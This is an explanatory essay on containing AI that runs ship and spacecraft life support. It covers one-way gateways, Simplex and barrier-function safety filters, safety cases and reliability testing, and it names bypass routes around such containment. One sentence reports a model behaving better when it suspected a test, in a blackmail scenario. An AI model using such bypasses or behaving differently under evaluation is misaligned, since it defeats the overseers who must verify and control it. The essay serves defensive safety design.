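The 2025 guidance recommends that any process using AI be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the fallback takes over. Some equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so owners should also control when a supplier's AI features are on. A ship can lose its satellite link in a storm, so a scrubber that depended on a supplier's server would be a poor choice.

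The agencies urge the most caution about active control. They advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly and a problem can grow before operators notice it. If an AI changes control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person.

The guidance is voluntary, so a shipowner could ignore it without breaking any law. The binding rules for a merchant ship come from other sources, including the class rules that divide a new ship's networks into zones. The guidance is still useful evidence of what security agencies consider prudent, and an owner who departed from it would need a good reason.

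### A one-way path to an AI adviser

A ship could follow this advice by giving its AI a copy of the life-support data and no route back. For a carbon dioxide scrubber, the path would look like this:

1. A sensor in the cabin sends its reading to the scrubber's own controller, which runs the fan and valves. A separate wire from the sensor triggers the siren.
2. The controller sends a copy of the reading, the fan speed and the valve positions to a one-way gateway.
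3. The gateway passes the data to the AI's computer. It could have a light source on the controller's side and a light detector on the AI's side, with no fibre running the other way.
4. The AI looks for trends and displays its advice on its own screen, for example that one bed is filling faster than last week and its heater may be weak.
5. A crew member checks the advice against the sensor's own display or a portable gas meter.
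6. If the crew member agrees, they change the setting by hand at the scrubber's panel, which has no connection to the AI.

Because the gateway is one-way, the AI cannot ask the controller to resend a lost reading. The controller should therefore number and timestamp each message, and the AI's screen should show how old its data are. Otherwise, if the link broke, the AI could report that the air is good based on yesterday's readings.

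With this arrangement, the AI cannot open a valve, change a set point, recalibrate the sensor or cancel the alarm, whatever its reason for trying. An engineer can check this by inspecting the gateway and tracing the cables, without having to understand the model. The FBI likewise recommends one-way gateways for applications that need data from a safety system.

The gateway protects the scrubber controller only if the AI has no other path to it. A maintenance laptop that plugs into both the AI's computer and the controller would bypass the gateway, much as the shared terminals did in Saudi Arabia. So would a USB stick, a wireless link that a supplier added for updates, or an AI elsewhere on the ship that can cut the scrubber's power to save electricity. The crew should update the controller's software from a computer that the AI never uses.

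### Bad advice that the crew follow

A one-way link stops the AI from sending commands to the controls, but the AI can still influence the crew who operate them. It might misread a failing sensor and recommend switching off a working scrubber, or report smoke in the wrong compartment and lead the crew to shut off the air to the people inside. An attacker could mislead the crew in the same ways through the AI's screen. The crew's main display should take its readings directly from the sensors, so the AI's version is never the only one they see.

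This risk also makes it harder to classify the system under ISO/IEC TR 5469. The link seems to put the AI at Level D, where it has no effect on the safety function. But if the crew regularly act on its advice, the AI can change how often the safety system has to step in, which is a Level C effect. No adequate methods are known for an opaque Class III model at that level. The owner could make a better case for Level D by showing that the automatic protections work equally well whatever the crew do on the AI's advice.

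Putting a human in the loop can add risk, according to the technical report. In its example, a self-driving car slows for black ice, and the driver, who cannot see the ice, does not understand why and takes over. A crew might similarly reject a correct warning about a slow leak because their own gauges still look normal. An adviser should show the readings behind its advice so that the crew can check them.

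False warnings make good judgement harder. The agencies advise owners to compare how often an AI gives false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a scrubber develops a serious fault once in 1,000 days. An AI checks it daily, catching 99% of faults but giving a false warning on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days it will give about ten false warnings and one real one. If the crew gets used to ignoring the false warnings, they may well ignore the real one too.

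An AI adviser that is nearly always right creates the opposite problem. The agencies warn that operators can lose manual skills and overlook information that the AI missed. They recommend training people to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. People can't reliably sense carbon dioxide until the level is already high, so a ship's crew should practise with portable meters and regularly run the air plant with the AI switched off.

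## Bounded command: data-centre cooling and the safety filter

A one-way link lets an AI study a ship's air plant but not run it. If the owner wants the AI to operate fans or valves, a safety filter has to check each command before it reaches the equipment. The filter is a simple, verified component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from a complex controller. This is also called run-time assurance, because the filter works while the equipment is running, whereas most testing ends before delivery.

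### Google's cooling system

In August 2018 Google announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version, which Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had developed in 2016, only made recommendations. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

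The operators learned from the advice but found that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) recounts that they asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without them. A ship's engineers might well ask the same thing after a few months with an AI adviser.

Every five minutes, the new system sent readings from thousands of sensors to an AI in the cloud. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The AI chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety constraints and sent it back to the data centre.

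Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the doubtful ones.
- Each chosen action has to pass two checks, one against constraints that the operators defined for the AI and another by the data centre's own control system, which has its own constraints.
- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is violating a safety constraint.
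- If it does, control automatically passes to a neutral state.
- The handover is gradual, so the equipment does not change suddenly.
- The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules run the cooling whenever AI control ends.
- Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

The on-site check is the most useful safeguard to copy on a ship. The confidence estimate comes from the AI itself, so a bad action would pass the confidence check if the AI wrongly gave it a high score. The local control system can reject a bad action regardless of that score, as long as the AI cannot edit the local constraints.

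Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%, compared with performance before AI control. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was surprised that the AI had learned to save energy by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal. Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

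A good record within narrow limits is weak evidence that wider limits would be safe, because wider limits let the AI put the equipment into states it has never been in before. A shipowner would be tempted in the same way to loosen the limits after each month without trouble.

Google's results show that an AI can save a lot of energy within fixed bounds, but they are weaker evidence that the bounds prevent accidents. The account comes from the developers, covers only months of operation, and does not report how often the local checks rejected an action. The stakes were also lower than on a ship, where people depend on life support for breathable air.

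### A simple controller behind a complex one

The general method, known as the Simplex architecture, is older than Google's system. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from the same university, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

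Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one with a proof that it works. The fast program runs first, but it may only rearrange the items, not change them. A simple checker then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

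Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would lead to. The system accepts the complex controller's command if the simple controller could still recover from that state, and rejects it if recovery might be impossible.

A Simplex system therefore has a complex controller, a simple verified backup, and a switch between them. The switch has to act while the backup can still recover the system, before any limit is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but no brakes can stop it in time.

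According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, which engineers had used for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it keeps working despite the faults its designers have planned for. On a ship, the first requirement means that the AI must not be able to change the filter's program or limits. Running the filter on a separate processor that the AI's computer cannot write to would be a straightforward way to meet it.

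A filter can also guard against a human controller's failure. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

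The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch helped pilots trust it. When the supervised controller is an AI, only the crew should have that switch.

### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM, develops the Simplex idea into requirements for unmanned aircraft. It may also apply to some parts of crewed aircraft. The standard has no force at sea, but its design would suit a ship's air plant.

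F3269 places four verified components around an unverified "complex function", which may be an AI:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data;
- a safety monitor, which looks for dangerous behaviour;
- a recovery function, which can keep the system safe;
- a switch, which lets exactly one controller command the equipment at a time.

The standard sets a limit that must never be crossed and an earlier threshold at which the recovery function takes over. The gap between them has to cover the whole recovery, including the time to read the sensor, recognise the problem, switch controllers and bring the system back. If the system crosses the limit, the filter has failed, even if nobody is hurt.

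Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers need both a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it at every operating point. Where either is missing, designers must add it or forbid the complex function to operate there. The filter's components must also meet the level of assurance that the job demands. If a wrong command could kill the crew, the filter needs the strictest development and testing, although the AI behind it does not.

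With a filter, engineers can change the AI without a complete new safety review. The filter does not depend on how the AI reaches its decisions, so they do not have to verify the filter again after each update. That would help with models that suppliers replace every few months. But it works only for hazards the filter covers, and an updated model might take a harmful action that the filter's designers never thought to limit. ASTM warns designers not to use a filter as a substitute for a well-designed complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise want some confidence in the main controller.

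### A vent valve, step by step

Suppose an AI on a spacecraft controls a valve that vents cabin air into space. The cabin has a volume of 100 m³ and a pressure of 101.3 kPa, and the designers want the pressure never to fall below 96 kPa. At 96 kPa, or 720 mmHg, the inspired oxygen pressure would be (720 − 47) × 0.209, or 141 mmHg, well above NASA's hourly limit of 127 mmHg.

The filter needs a model of how fast the air escapes. Air rushing into a vacuum reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point of the opening and cannot go faster there, a condition called choked flow. Sound travels at 343.2 m/s in air at 20 °C, but the escaping air thins and cools as it speeds up. For air, this multiplies the effective speed by (5/6)³, or 0.579, giving about 199 m/s.

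Each second, an opening with an area of *A* square metres therefore removes 199 × *A* cubic metres of cabin air. If the cabin stays at 20 °C, its pressure *P* falls by the same fraction as its air:

dP/dt = −199 × A × P / V

*V* is the cabin's volume. The formula assumes a discharge coefficient of 1, which means that air passes through the whole opening at full flow. Real openings pass somewhat less, so the assumption is conservative.

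An opening of 5 cm² is 0.0005 m². The cabin would lose 199 × 0.0005 / 100 of its air each second, or about 0.1%. At first the pressure would fall by about 0.1 kPa a second. The time to reach the floor is:

t = V / (199 × A) × ln(101.3 / 96) = 1,005 × 0.0537 ≈ 54 seconds

At this opening, the inspired oxygen would fall to NASA's absolute minimum of 122 mmHg after about three minutes. An AI that made decisions every five minutes, as Google's did, would not make its next one until the oxygen was already below that limit. The filter therefore has to run much more often than the AI.

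### The barrier function

A control barrier function is a way to calculate how much the AI may do at each moment. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, begin with a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the cabin, *h* is the pressure above the floor:

h = P − 96

The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

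The condition limits how quickly the margin can shrink. When the margin is large, the pressure may fall fairly fast. As the margin shrinks, the permitted rate falls too, and at the floor it reaches zero. The constant α sets how cautious the filter is, and a smaller α means a slower approach. (In the general theory, α can be a function that increases with *h*.)

With α at 0.001 per second, the calculation for a full cabin goes like this:

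1. The margin is 101.3 − 96, or 5.3 kPa.
2. The pressure may fall by at most 0.001 × 5.3, or 0.0053 kPa a second.
3. The valve's effect on the pressure must stay within that rate, so 199 × A × 101.3 / 100 ≤ 0.0053.
4. Solving for *A* gives 0.000026 m², or about 0.26 cm².

If the AI commands an opening of 0.1 cm², the filter passes the command unchanged, but it reduces a command of 5 cm² to 0.26 cm². Filters of this kind generally output the safe command closest to the one they received.

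| Cabin pressure | Margin above the floor | Largest opening allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 101.3 kPa | 5.3 kPa | 0.26 cm² |
| 99 kPa | 3 kPa | 0.15 cm² |
| 97 kPa | 1 kPa | 0.05 cm² |
| 96 kPa | 0 | Closed |

If the AI always asked for the largest opening, the margin would halve about every eleven and a half minutes. After an hour, 0.14 kPa would be left. In the model, the pressure would approach 96 kPa but never reach it.

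The theory also covers a system that noise or modelling errors have pushed past the limit. Ames and colleagues show that a controller satisfying the condition will bring it back. Below 96 kPa, *h* is negative, so the condition requires the pressure to rise. Closing the vent only stops the loss of air, so the cabin also needs an air supply that the filter can turn on. Without one, the guarantee of recovery does not apply.

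### Sensor error and a slow valve

Suppose the sensor may read up to 0.5 kPa too high. A filter that treated its readings as exact could let the true pressure drift down towards 95.5 kPa. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a paper on small drones with unreliable satellite navigation, describes the standard remedy, in which the filter assumes the worst state consistent with its data. If the sensor reads 101.3 kPa, the filter uses 100.8 kPa. The margin then falls to 4.8 kPa and the largest opening to 0.24 cm².

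The correction is small when the cabin is at full pressure but larger near the minimum allowed pressure. At a reading of 97 kPa, the true margin might be only half a kilopascal, so the permitted opening falls by half. At 96.5 kPa, the valve has to close completely.

The valve also needs time to move. If it takes ten seconds to close, the filter should assume that it stays fully open for those ten seconds. A slow valve is much less dangerous when the opening is small: the cabin would lose about 1 kPa in that time through a 5 cm² opening, but only 0.05 kPa through 0.26 cm². After allowing for both the delay and the sensor error, the largest opening the filter could allow would still be about 0.24 cm².

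The filter must also check the pressure often enough. The mathematics assumes continuous checking, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, cautions that the guarantee does not automatically hold for a computer that samples at intervals. With α at 0.001, this filter could check once a minute and still be safe. With α at 0.02, it would allow the full 5 cm² at the start, and the pressure would reach the floor after 54 seconds, six seconds before the next check.

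A Simplex switch could protect the same cabin with less calculation. It would let the AI control the valve until the sensor read 97.5 kPa, then close the valve. That threshold is the 96 kPa floor plus 1 kPa for the slow valve and 0.5 kPa for the sensor error. With the valve at 5 cm², the AI could lower the cabin from full pressure to the threshold in 38 seconds. Under the original barrier filter, without the corrections, it would need about 21 minutes.

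The switch is easier to build and inspect, but the barrier filter gives the crew far more time to notice a problem. For an occupied cabin, the extra time is probably worth the added complexity, since this filter needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

Engineers disagree about which method causes chattering, in which equipment switches rapidly back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex-type switches and expect barrier filters to act smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies chattering and computing demands as problems with barrier filters, and favours Simplex for machines with limited computers. A ship's designer can avoid the worst chattering by making the switch latch, so that once it closes the vent, the vent stays closed until a crew member resets the switch.

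### A filter in flight

In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried a filter based on barrier functions on a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test scenarios over five flights. The filter had to keep the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force while a human pilot tried to break them.

Far from a limit, the pilot had full control. Closer in, the filter mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

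actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ rose smoothly from near 0 to 1 as the aircraft approached the limit. In one test, the filter kept the altitude within the required range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, although the pilot pushed against both ends. It also kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace, even when the pilot steered towards it.

The g-force went slightly over its limit because the filter capped the commanded g-force, not the actual one, and the aircraft's response overshot the command by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues had simplified how the controls respond. The vent valve could also overshoot. A valve commanded to open 0.26 cm² might briefly open 0.3 cm², so the designers should measure how the real valve moves and set the limit a little lower.

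The aircraft also bobbed up and down near its altitude limits because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. A stronger filter would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Designers have no such reason to preserve an AI's control of a vent, so they can make its filter as strong as they like.

The flights are good evidence that a barrier filter can work on a fast, complicated machine against someone trying to defeat it. But fourteen scenarios are a small sample, and the opponent was a test pilot following a plan. An AI or an intruder could try thousands of command sequences to find a weakness. Cabin pressure, though, is much easier to model than a fighter jet.

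### Other ways to limit a command

Designers have cheaper ways to limit what an AI can do. The table applies them to the same cabin, where the valve could open to 5 cm² without these limits and no air supply replaces what escapes.

| Limit | Example | What the AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The valve opens by at most 0.1 cm² a second | Reach the floor in 79 seconds instead of 54 |
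| Command whitelist | The AI can send only "close" and "open to 0.1 cm²" | Reach the floor in 45 minutes |
| Hardware timer | The valve closes after 20 seconds | Reach the floor during the third opening |
| Mechanical stop | A metal stop prevents the valve from opening beyond 0.26 cm² | Reach the floor in 17 minutes |
| Barrier filter | The permitted opening shrinks as the pressure falls | Bring the pressure close to the floor |

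A rate limit on this valve offers little protection because even a gradual opening soon becomes a large one. Rate limits suit slow equipment better. If an AI is allowed to change the cabin's temperature set point by only 1 °C an hour, the crew will have time to notice and object before anyone is in danger.

A command whitelist lists the only commands the equipment will accept from the AI. It is easy to inspect and protects very well when the dangerous command is not on it. But a permitted command can still do harm if the AI sends it at the wrong time or too often. A timer has a similar weakness, so it needs a second rule, such as a limit of one opening an hour, and the AI must not be able to reset the clock.

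The mechanical stop is the hardest to defeat because it needs no sensor, power or software, and an intruder on the ship's network cannot move it. But it cannot detect low pressure, so it only slows the loss.

A stop and a barrier filter work well together. The filter keeps cabin pressure above the floor, and if the filter fails, the stop gives the crew 17 minutes to respond instead of 54 seconds. But the small opening the stop allows is almost useless for venting poisoned air, since it would take nearly four hours to halve the cabin's pressure. The ship would need a larger emergency vent, which the crew should operate by hand.

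### How a filter can fail

Any filter that uses a measurement can fail when that measurement is wrong. If the pressure sensor sticks at 101.3 kPa, the filter will keep allowing a 0.26 cm² opening as the air runs out. Cabin pressure would fall below the floor after 17 minutes, and oxygen would fall below NASA's minimum after an hour.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the effects of their actions, notes that a filter relying on the same corrupted data as the AI can repeat the AI's mistake. The filter therefore needs its own sensor, which the AI cannot recalibrate. The filter can also compare the readings with its model. At an opening of 0.26 cm², the pressure should fall by about 0.3 kPa in the first minute. If the reading hasn't changed, the sensor or valve is faulty or something is replacing the air, and the filter should close the vent until a person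 finds the cause.

The model itself may be wrong, particularly after damage. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Suppose a small meteoroid makes a hole of 0.1 cm² in the cabin wall. The leak alone would bring the cabin down to its pressure floor in 45 minutes. If the AI keeps venting as much as the filter allows, it takes only 22 minutes. The filter slows the venting as the pressure drops, but its calculation leaves out the hole. If the pressure falls faster than predicted, the filter should stop all venting and sound the alarm.

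Commands that are harmless one at a time can also cause harm together. Suppose the cabin does have an air supply that automatically replaces whatever the AI vents. The pressure would stay at 101.3 kPa until the supply tanks ran out, so the filter would keep permitting an opening of 0.26 cm². The ship would lose about 23 kilograms of air an hour, and in a little over five hours it would vent as much air as the cabin holds.

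A limit on the total amount vented each day would prevent this, as would a second barrier function for the gas left in the tanks. But the designers have to anticipate each such hazard. A pressure filter would also let an AI slow the fans, switch off a spare scrubber and close a damper, even if the three commands together left someone in stale air. Separate filters on those devices might each approve their own command, so one component needs to check the combined effect on the air that people breathe.

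The hardest case is equipment with no safe state to fall back on. Google's data centres could return to conventional cooling, and a vent can close. Fire-fighting gas has no safe default when someone may still be inside a burning engine room, so no simple backup can be relied on to act correctly. The filter would have to allow or block the command before the gas is released, using the same uncertain information that the AI has about who is in the room.

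A filter is therefore a poor reason to give an AI control of the gas. Inhibits that the AI cannot remove give better protection.

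## The safety case written out, and the objections to it

A shipowner could fit inhibits, one-way links and filters and still overlook a path from the AI to the air supply. A safety case brings these protections together in one argument, so that other people can look for any path the owner missed.

### How engineers build one

A safety case has four parts: a claim, its context, the evidence and an argument. The claim might be that the AI cannot open the cabin vent. The context is the conditions under which the claim holds, which here would be a particular ship with its present wiring. The evidence might be a wiring diagram and a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the vent opens only if current reaches its motor, and no circuit runs from the AI's computer to the motor's power supply.

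It is easy to write a safety case that leaves out the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published safety case that claims an AI model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The case gives evidence for this claim but doesn't explain how the evidence supports it.

Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start one during design and keep it current until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers test too, but their safety cases also depend on earlier design decisions made to prevent harm.

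A bad safety case can itself be dangerous because it reassures people. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, recalls in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's makers spent four years on its safety case. Crews and engineers at its base had no part in the work, and very few knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

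The makers had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hot pipe was among them, and the defence ministry's team later rated that risk "tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

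A shipowner could make the same mistake by buying a safety case from the AI's supplier and filing it away. Haddon-Cave recommends a short document that the organisation writes itself, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. It should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, because no system is absolutely safe. He also warns that complex argument diagrams, some of them yards long, give false comfort.

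Researchers at the University of York have adapted the method to AI. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers components that learn from data. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the complete system in eight stages, from defining the operating conditions to checking the finished machine. Its model argument has one branch for operation within the planned conditions and another for everything else, including times when a person takes control. A ship needs both branches because its crew may be asleep, unconscious or fighting a fire when something goes wrong.

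*ACCESS* (2024) builds a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle and uses formal verification, or mathematical proof, for the vehicle's safety controller. The vehicle has no crew, but a ship's designers could likewise use formal verification only for the small controller that protects the life-support equipment.

### The claim as a tree

The top claim is that no output of the embedded AI can make an occupied space unlivable. Its terms need definitions:

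- "Output" means everything that leaves the AI's computer, including commands, set points, files, requests for power and words on a screen.
- "Occupied" applies to any space where a person might be, unless someone has searched it and locked it.
- "Unlivable" needs numbers. A spacecraft could use NASA's floor for inspired oxygen, 122 mmHg, and Perry's emergency level for carbon dioxide, 2.63%.
- "Cannot" needs a limit, because any barrier can fail. Following the space station's rule for catastrophic hazards, the claim should still hold after any two other failures or operator errors.

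Four sub-claims support it, each with two parts:

- Claim 1: The AI cannot command a must-not-work function.
  - 1.1: No cable, network route or shared account leads from the AI to a vent or a gas release.
  - 1.2: The AI cannot change the data that other equipment uses to decide whether to vent or release gas.
- Claim 2: The AI cannot disable a must-work function.
  - 2.1: It cannot stop the scrubbers, fans or oxygen supply, or push them below a fixed minimum.
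  - 2.2: It cannot cut off their power or cooling.
- Claim 3: The AI cannot alter or silence an alarm or a sensor value.
  - 3.1: Each sensor has its own connection to the siren and to the crew's display.
  - 3.2: Only a person at the panel can reset an alarm, change its threshold or recalibrate a sensor.
- Claim 4: The crew can remove the AI without losing life support.
  - 4.1: They can disconnect it with a switch that it cannot block or reverse.
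  - 4.2: The air plant then runs on simple controllers and by hand for the rest of the voyage.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wiring and network diagrams that engineers have compared with the actual ship; a test in which they take over the AI's computer and try to open vents and release gas | A command that reaches the equipment, even if an interlock then blocks it; a maintenance laptop that connects to both sides; a list of valves that the AI can edit |
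| 2 | A power diagram; a test in which the AI's computer sends "off", zero and nonsense to everything it can reach while someone measures the air flow | A fan or scrubber that stops or drops below its minimum; a circuit breaker under the AI's control |
| 3 | Test gas at each sensor while the AI's computer tries to suppress the alarm | A silent siren, a wrong number on the crew's display, or a threshold file that the AI can write to |
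| 4 | Drills in which the crew disconnect the AI without notice and run the plant for at least a day | A function that stops, a watch that cannot run the plant, or an AI that reconnects itself |

Claims 1 and 2 support the top claim by covering both ways equipment can make a space unlivable. A fault the AI did not cause can also kill if nobody learns of it, so claim 3 protects the warnings. Claim 4 gives the crew a remedy for whatever the designers overlooked, as long as the emergency is slow enough for them to use it.

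Both of these claims apply to fire-fighting gas, so the AI must not be able to release it or to stop the crew from releasing it.

This argument fails if the list of functions is incomplete. A designer may remember the vents and gas bottles but forget a door lock or the pump that cools the oxygen generator. The engineers who run the plant are most likely to notice the omission, which is a practical reason to follow Haddon-Cave's advice and have them help write the case.

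A good meter would show the effect of a stopped scrubber within hours, so the drill for claim 4 can end before anyone feels ill. A full day is still sensible because it includes sleep, exercise and a change of watch.

All this evidence goes out of date. A supplier might add a wireless link for updates, or an electrician might move a fan to a circuit that the AI controls. Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work done before a system enters service, so the owner needs a separate rule for repeating the tests after every refit and software change.

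### Why clean tests cannot replace separation

A supplier might offer to show that the AI would never send a lethal command, which would seem to make the separation unnecessary. The usual evidence is a long series of tests without a failure.

The 95% upper bound of about 3/n, used earlier for the cabin vent, comes from a short calculation. If the AI fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the bound:

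(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

One hundred clean runs are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. To support a bound of one failure per billion hours, an AI would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years, without a failure. Ten thousand ships could collect those hours in 34 years if nobody changed the AI during that time.

Two papers from 1993 made this point about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

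Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record justifies for someone who starts with no other reason to trust the software. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a year without failure, there is only an even chance of another, and a one in six chance of five more. Good design methods can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that these methods could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

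One exception might seem to fit life support. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that makes decisions infrequently can be tested much faster than real time. An AI that adjusts the air every five minutes makes only 120 decisions in ten hours. By their formula, if testing each decision took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would be about 380 years on one computer but less than five months on a thousand.

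Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But they pointed out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and how it judges which answers are correct. For example, if the simulator treats cabin air as perfectly mixed, more runs will not reveal the danger of a stopped fan.

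The formula also assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure as real use. This doesn't hold if an attacker searches for an input that causes a failure, or if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, as one model did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

Adding a second AI to check the first helps less than it seems to. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. On average, the versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

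Separation is easier to check because it doesn't depend on what the AI decides. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this aiming for the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They would treat the AI as an untrusted black box and rely on guards outside it. They acknowledge that some guards need AI too, because only AI can interpret a camera image. A guard that monitors pressure or carbon dioxide doesn't need AI, but one that judges whether an engine room is empty might.

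Separation can also fail, for instance because of a forgotten cable. If the chance of such a gap is 1 in 10,000 and the AI has a 3% chance of sending a lethal command during a voyage, the chance of both is 3 in a million, so testing the AI is still worthwhile. But if an attacker is looking for the cable, the 3% no longer lowers the risk, which is then closer to 1 in 10,000.

### Crews make fatal mistakes too

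People have caused carbon dioxide accidents by stepping on valves, heating the wrong device and testing a gas system with colleagues in the room. An AI does not get tired or slip on a ladder, so it seems unfair to demand a failure rate of 1 in a billion from it when the people it would replace do much worse. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of argument for robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to make errors and a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

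The comparison depends on whether the AI replaces the crew's actions or adds to them. Suppose a crew sends a fatal command on 1 voyage in 10,000 and an AI does so on 1 in 100,000. Replacing the crew with the AI would cut the risk by 90%. Giving the AI the same controls while the crew kept using theirs as before would raise the risk to 1.1 in 10,000.

The objection is a strong one for routine work, such as adjusting fans, because the AI would take over actions from people. An owner could also test how the AI compares with the crew, since 300,000 simulated voyages without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000, as long as the simulator was realistic. But a crew hardly ever vents an occupied cabin or floods an engine room, so giving an AI access to those controls would mostly add to the crew's access rather than replace it.

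Most of the accidents whose causes Skaggs listed also happened during maintenance, and an AI at the control panel would not have stopped a man from slipping onto a valve.

People may also reasonably tolerate less risk from a machine than from a shipmate. Hawkins and colleagues note in SACE that directly comparing accident rates can therefore be a poor test of whether an autonomous system is safe enough.

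### A crew that cannot act

Smoke can overcome everyone aboard, and a crew near Mars may wait 40 minutes for an answer from Earth. Even an alert crew can be helpless, as on the Nimrod, where the fire started in a part of the fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case never dealt with the missing suppression system.

This is a good argument for automation, but fixed automatic protection can provide much of it by performing a predefined action when a sensor passes a set limit. Open-ended discretion lets an AI decide what the emergency is, what to do about it and whom to put at risk.

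| | Fixed automatic protection | Open-ended AI discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A named sensor passes a set limit | Whatever the AI concludes from its data |
| Response | One listed action | Any action its permissions allow |
| Testing | Engineers can try every trigger and response | Engineers can try only a sample of situations |
| Example | Close a valve when pressure falls too fast | Vent one compartment to save the others |

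Fixed protection can also kill people, as the *Nerpa*'s automatic gas mode may have done, so it needs the same inhibits in occupied spaces. Its advantage is that engineers can list in advance everything it might do.

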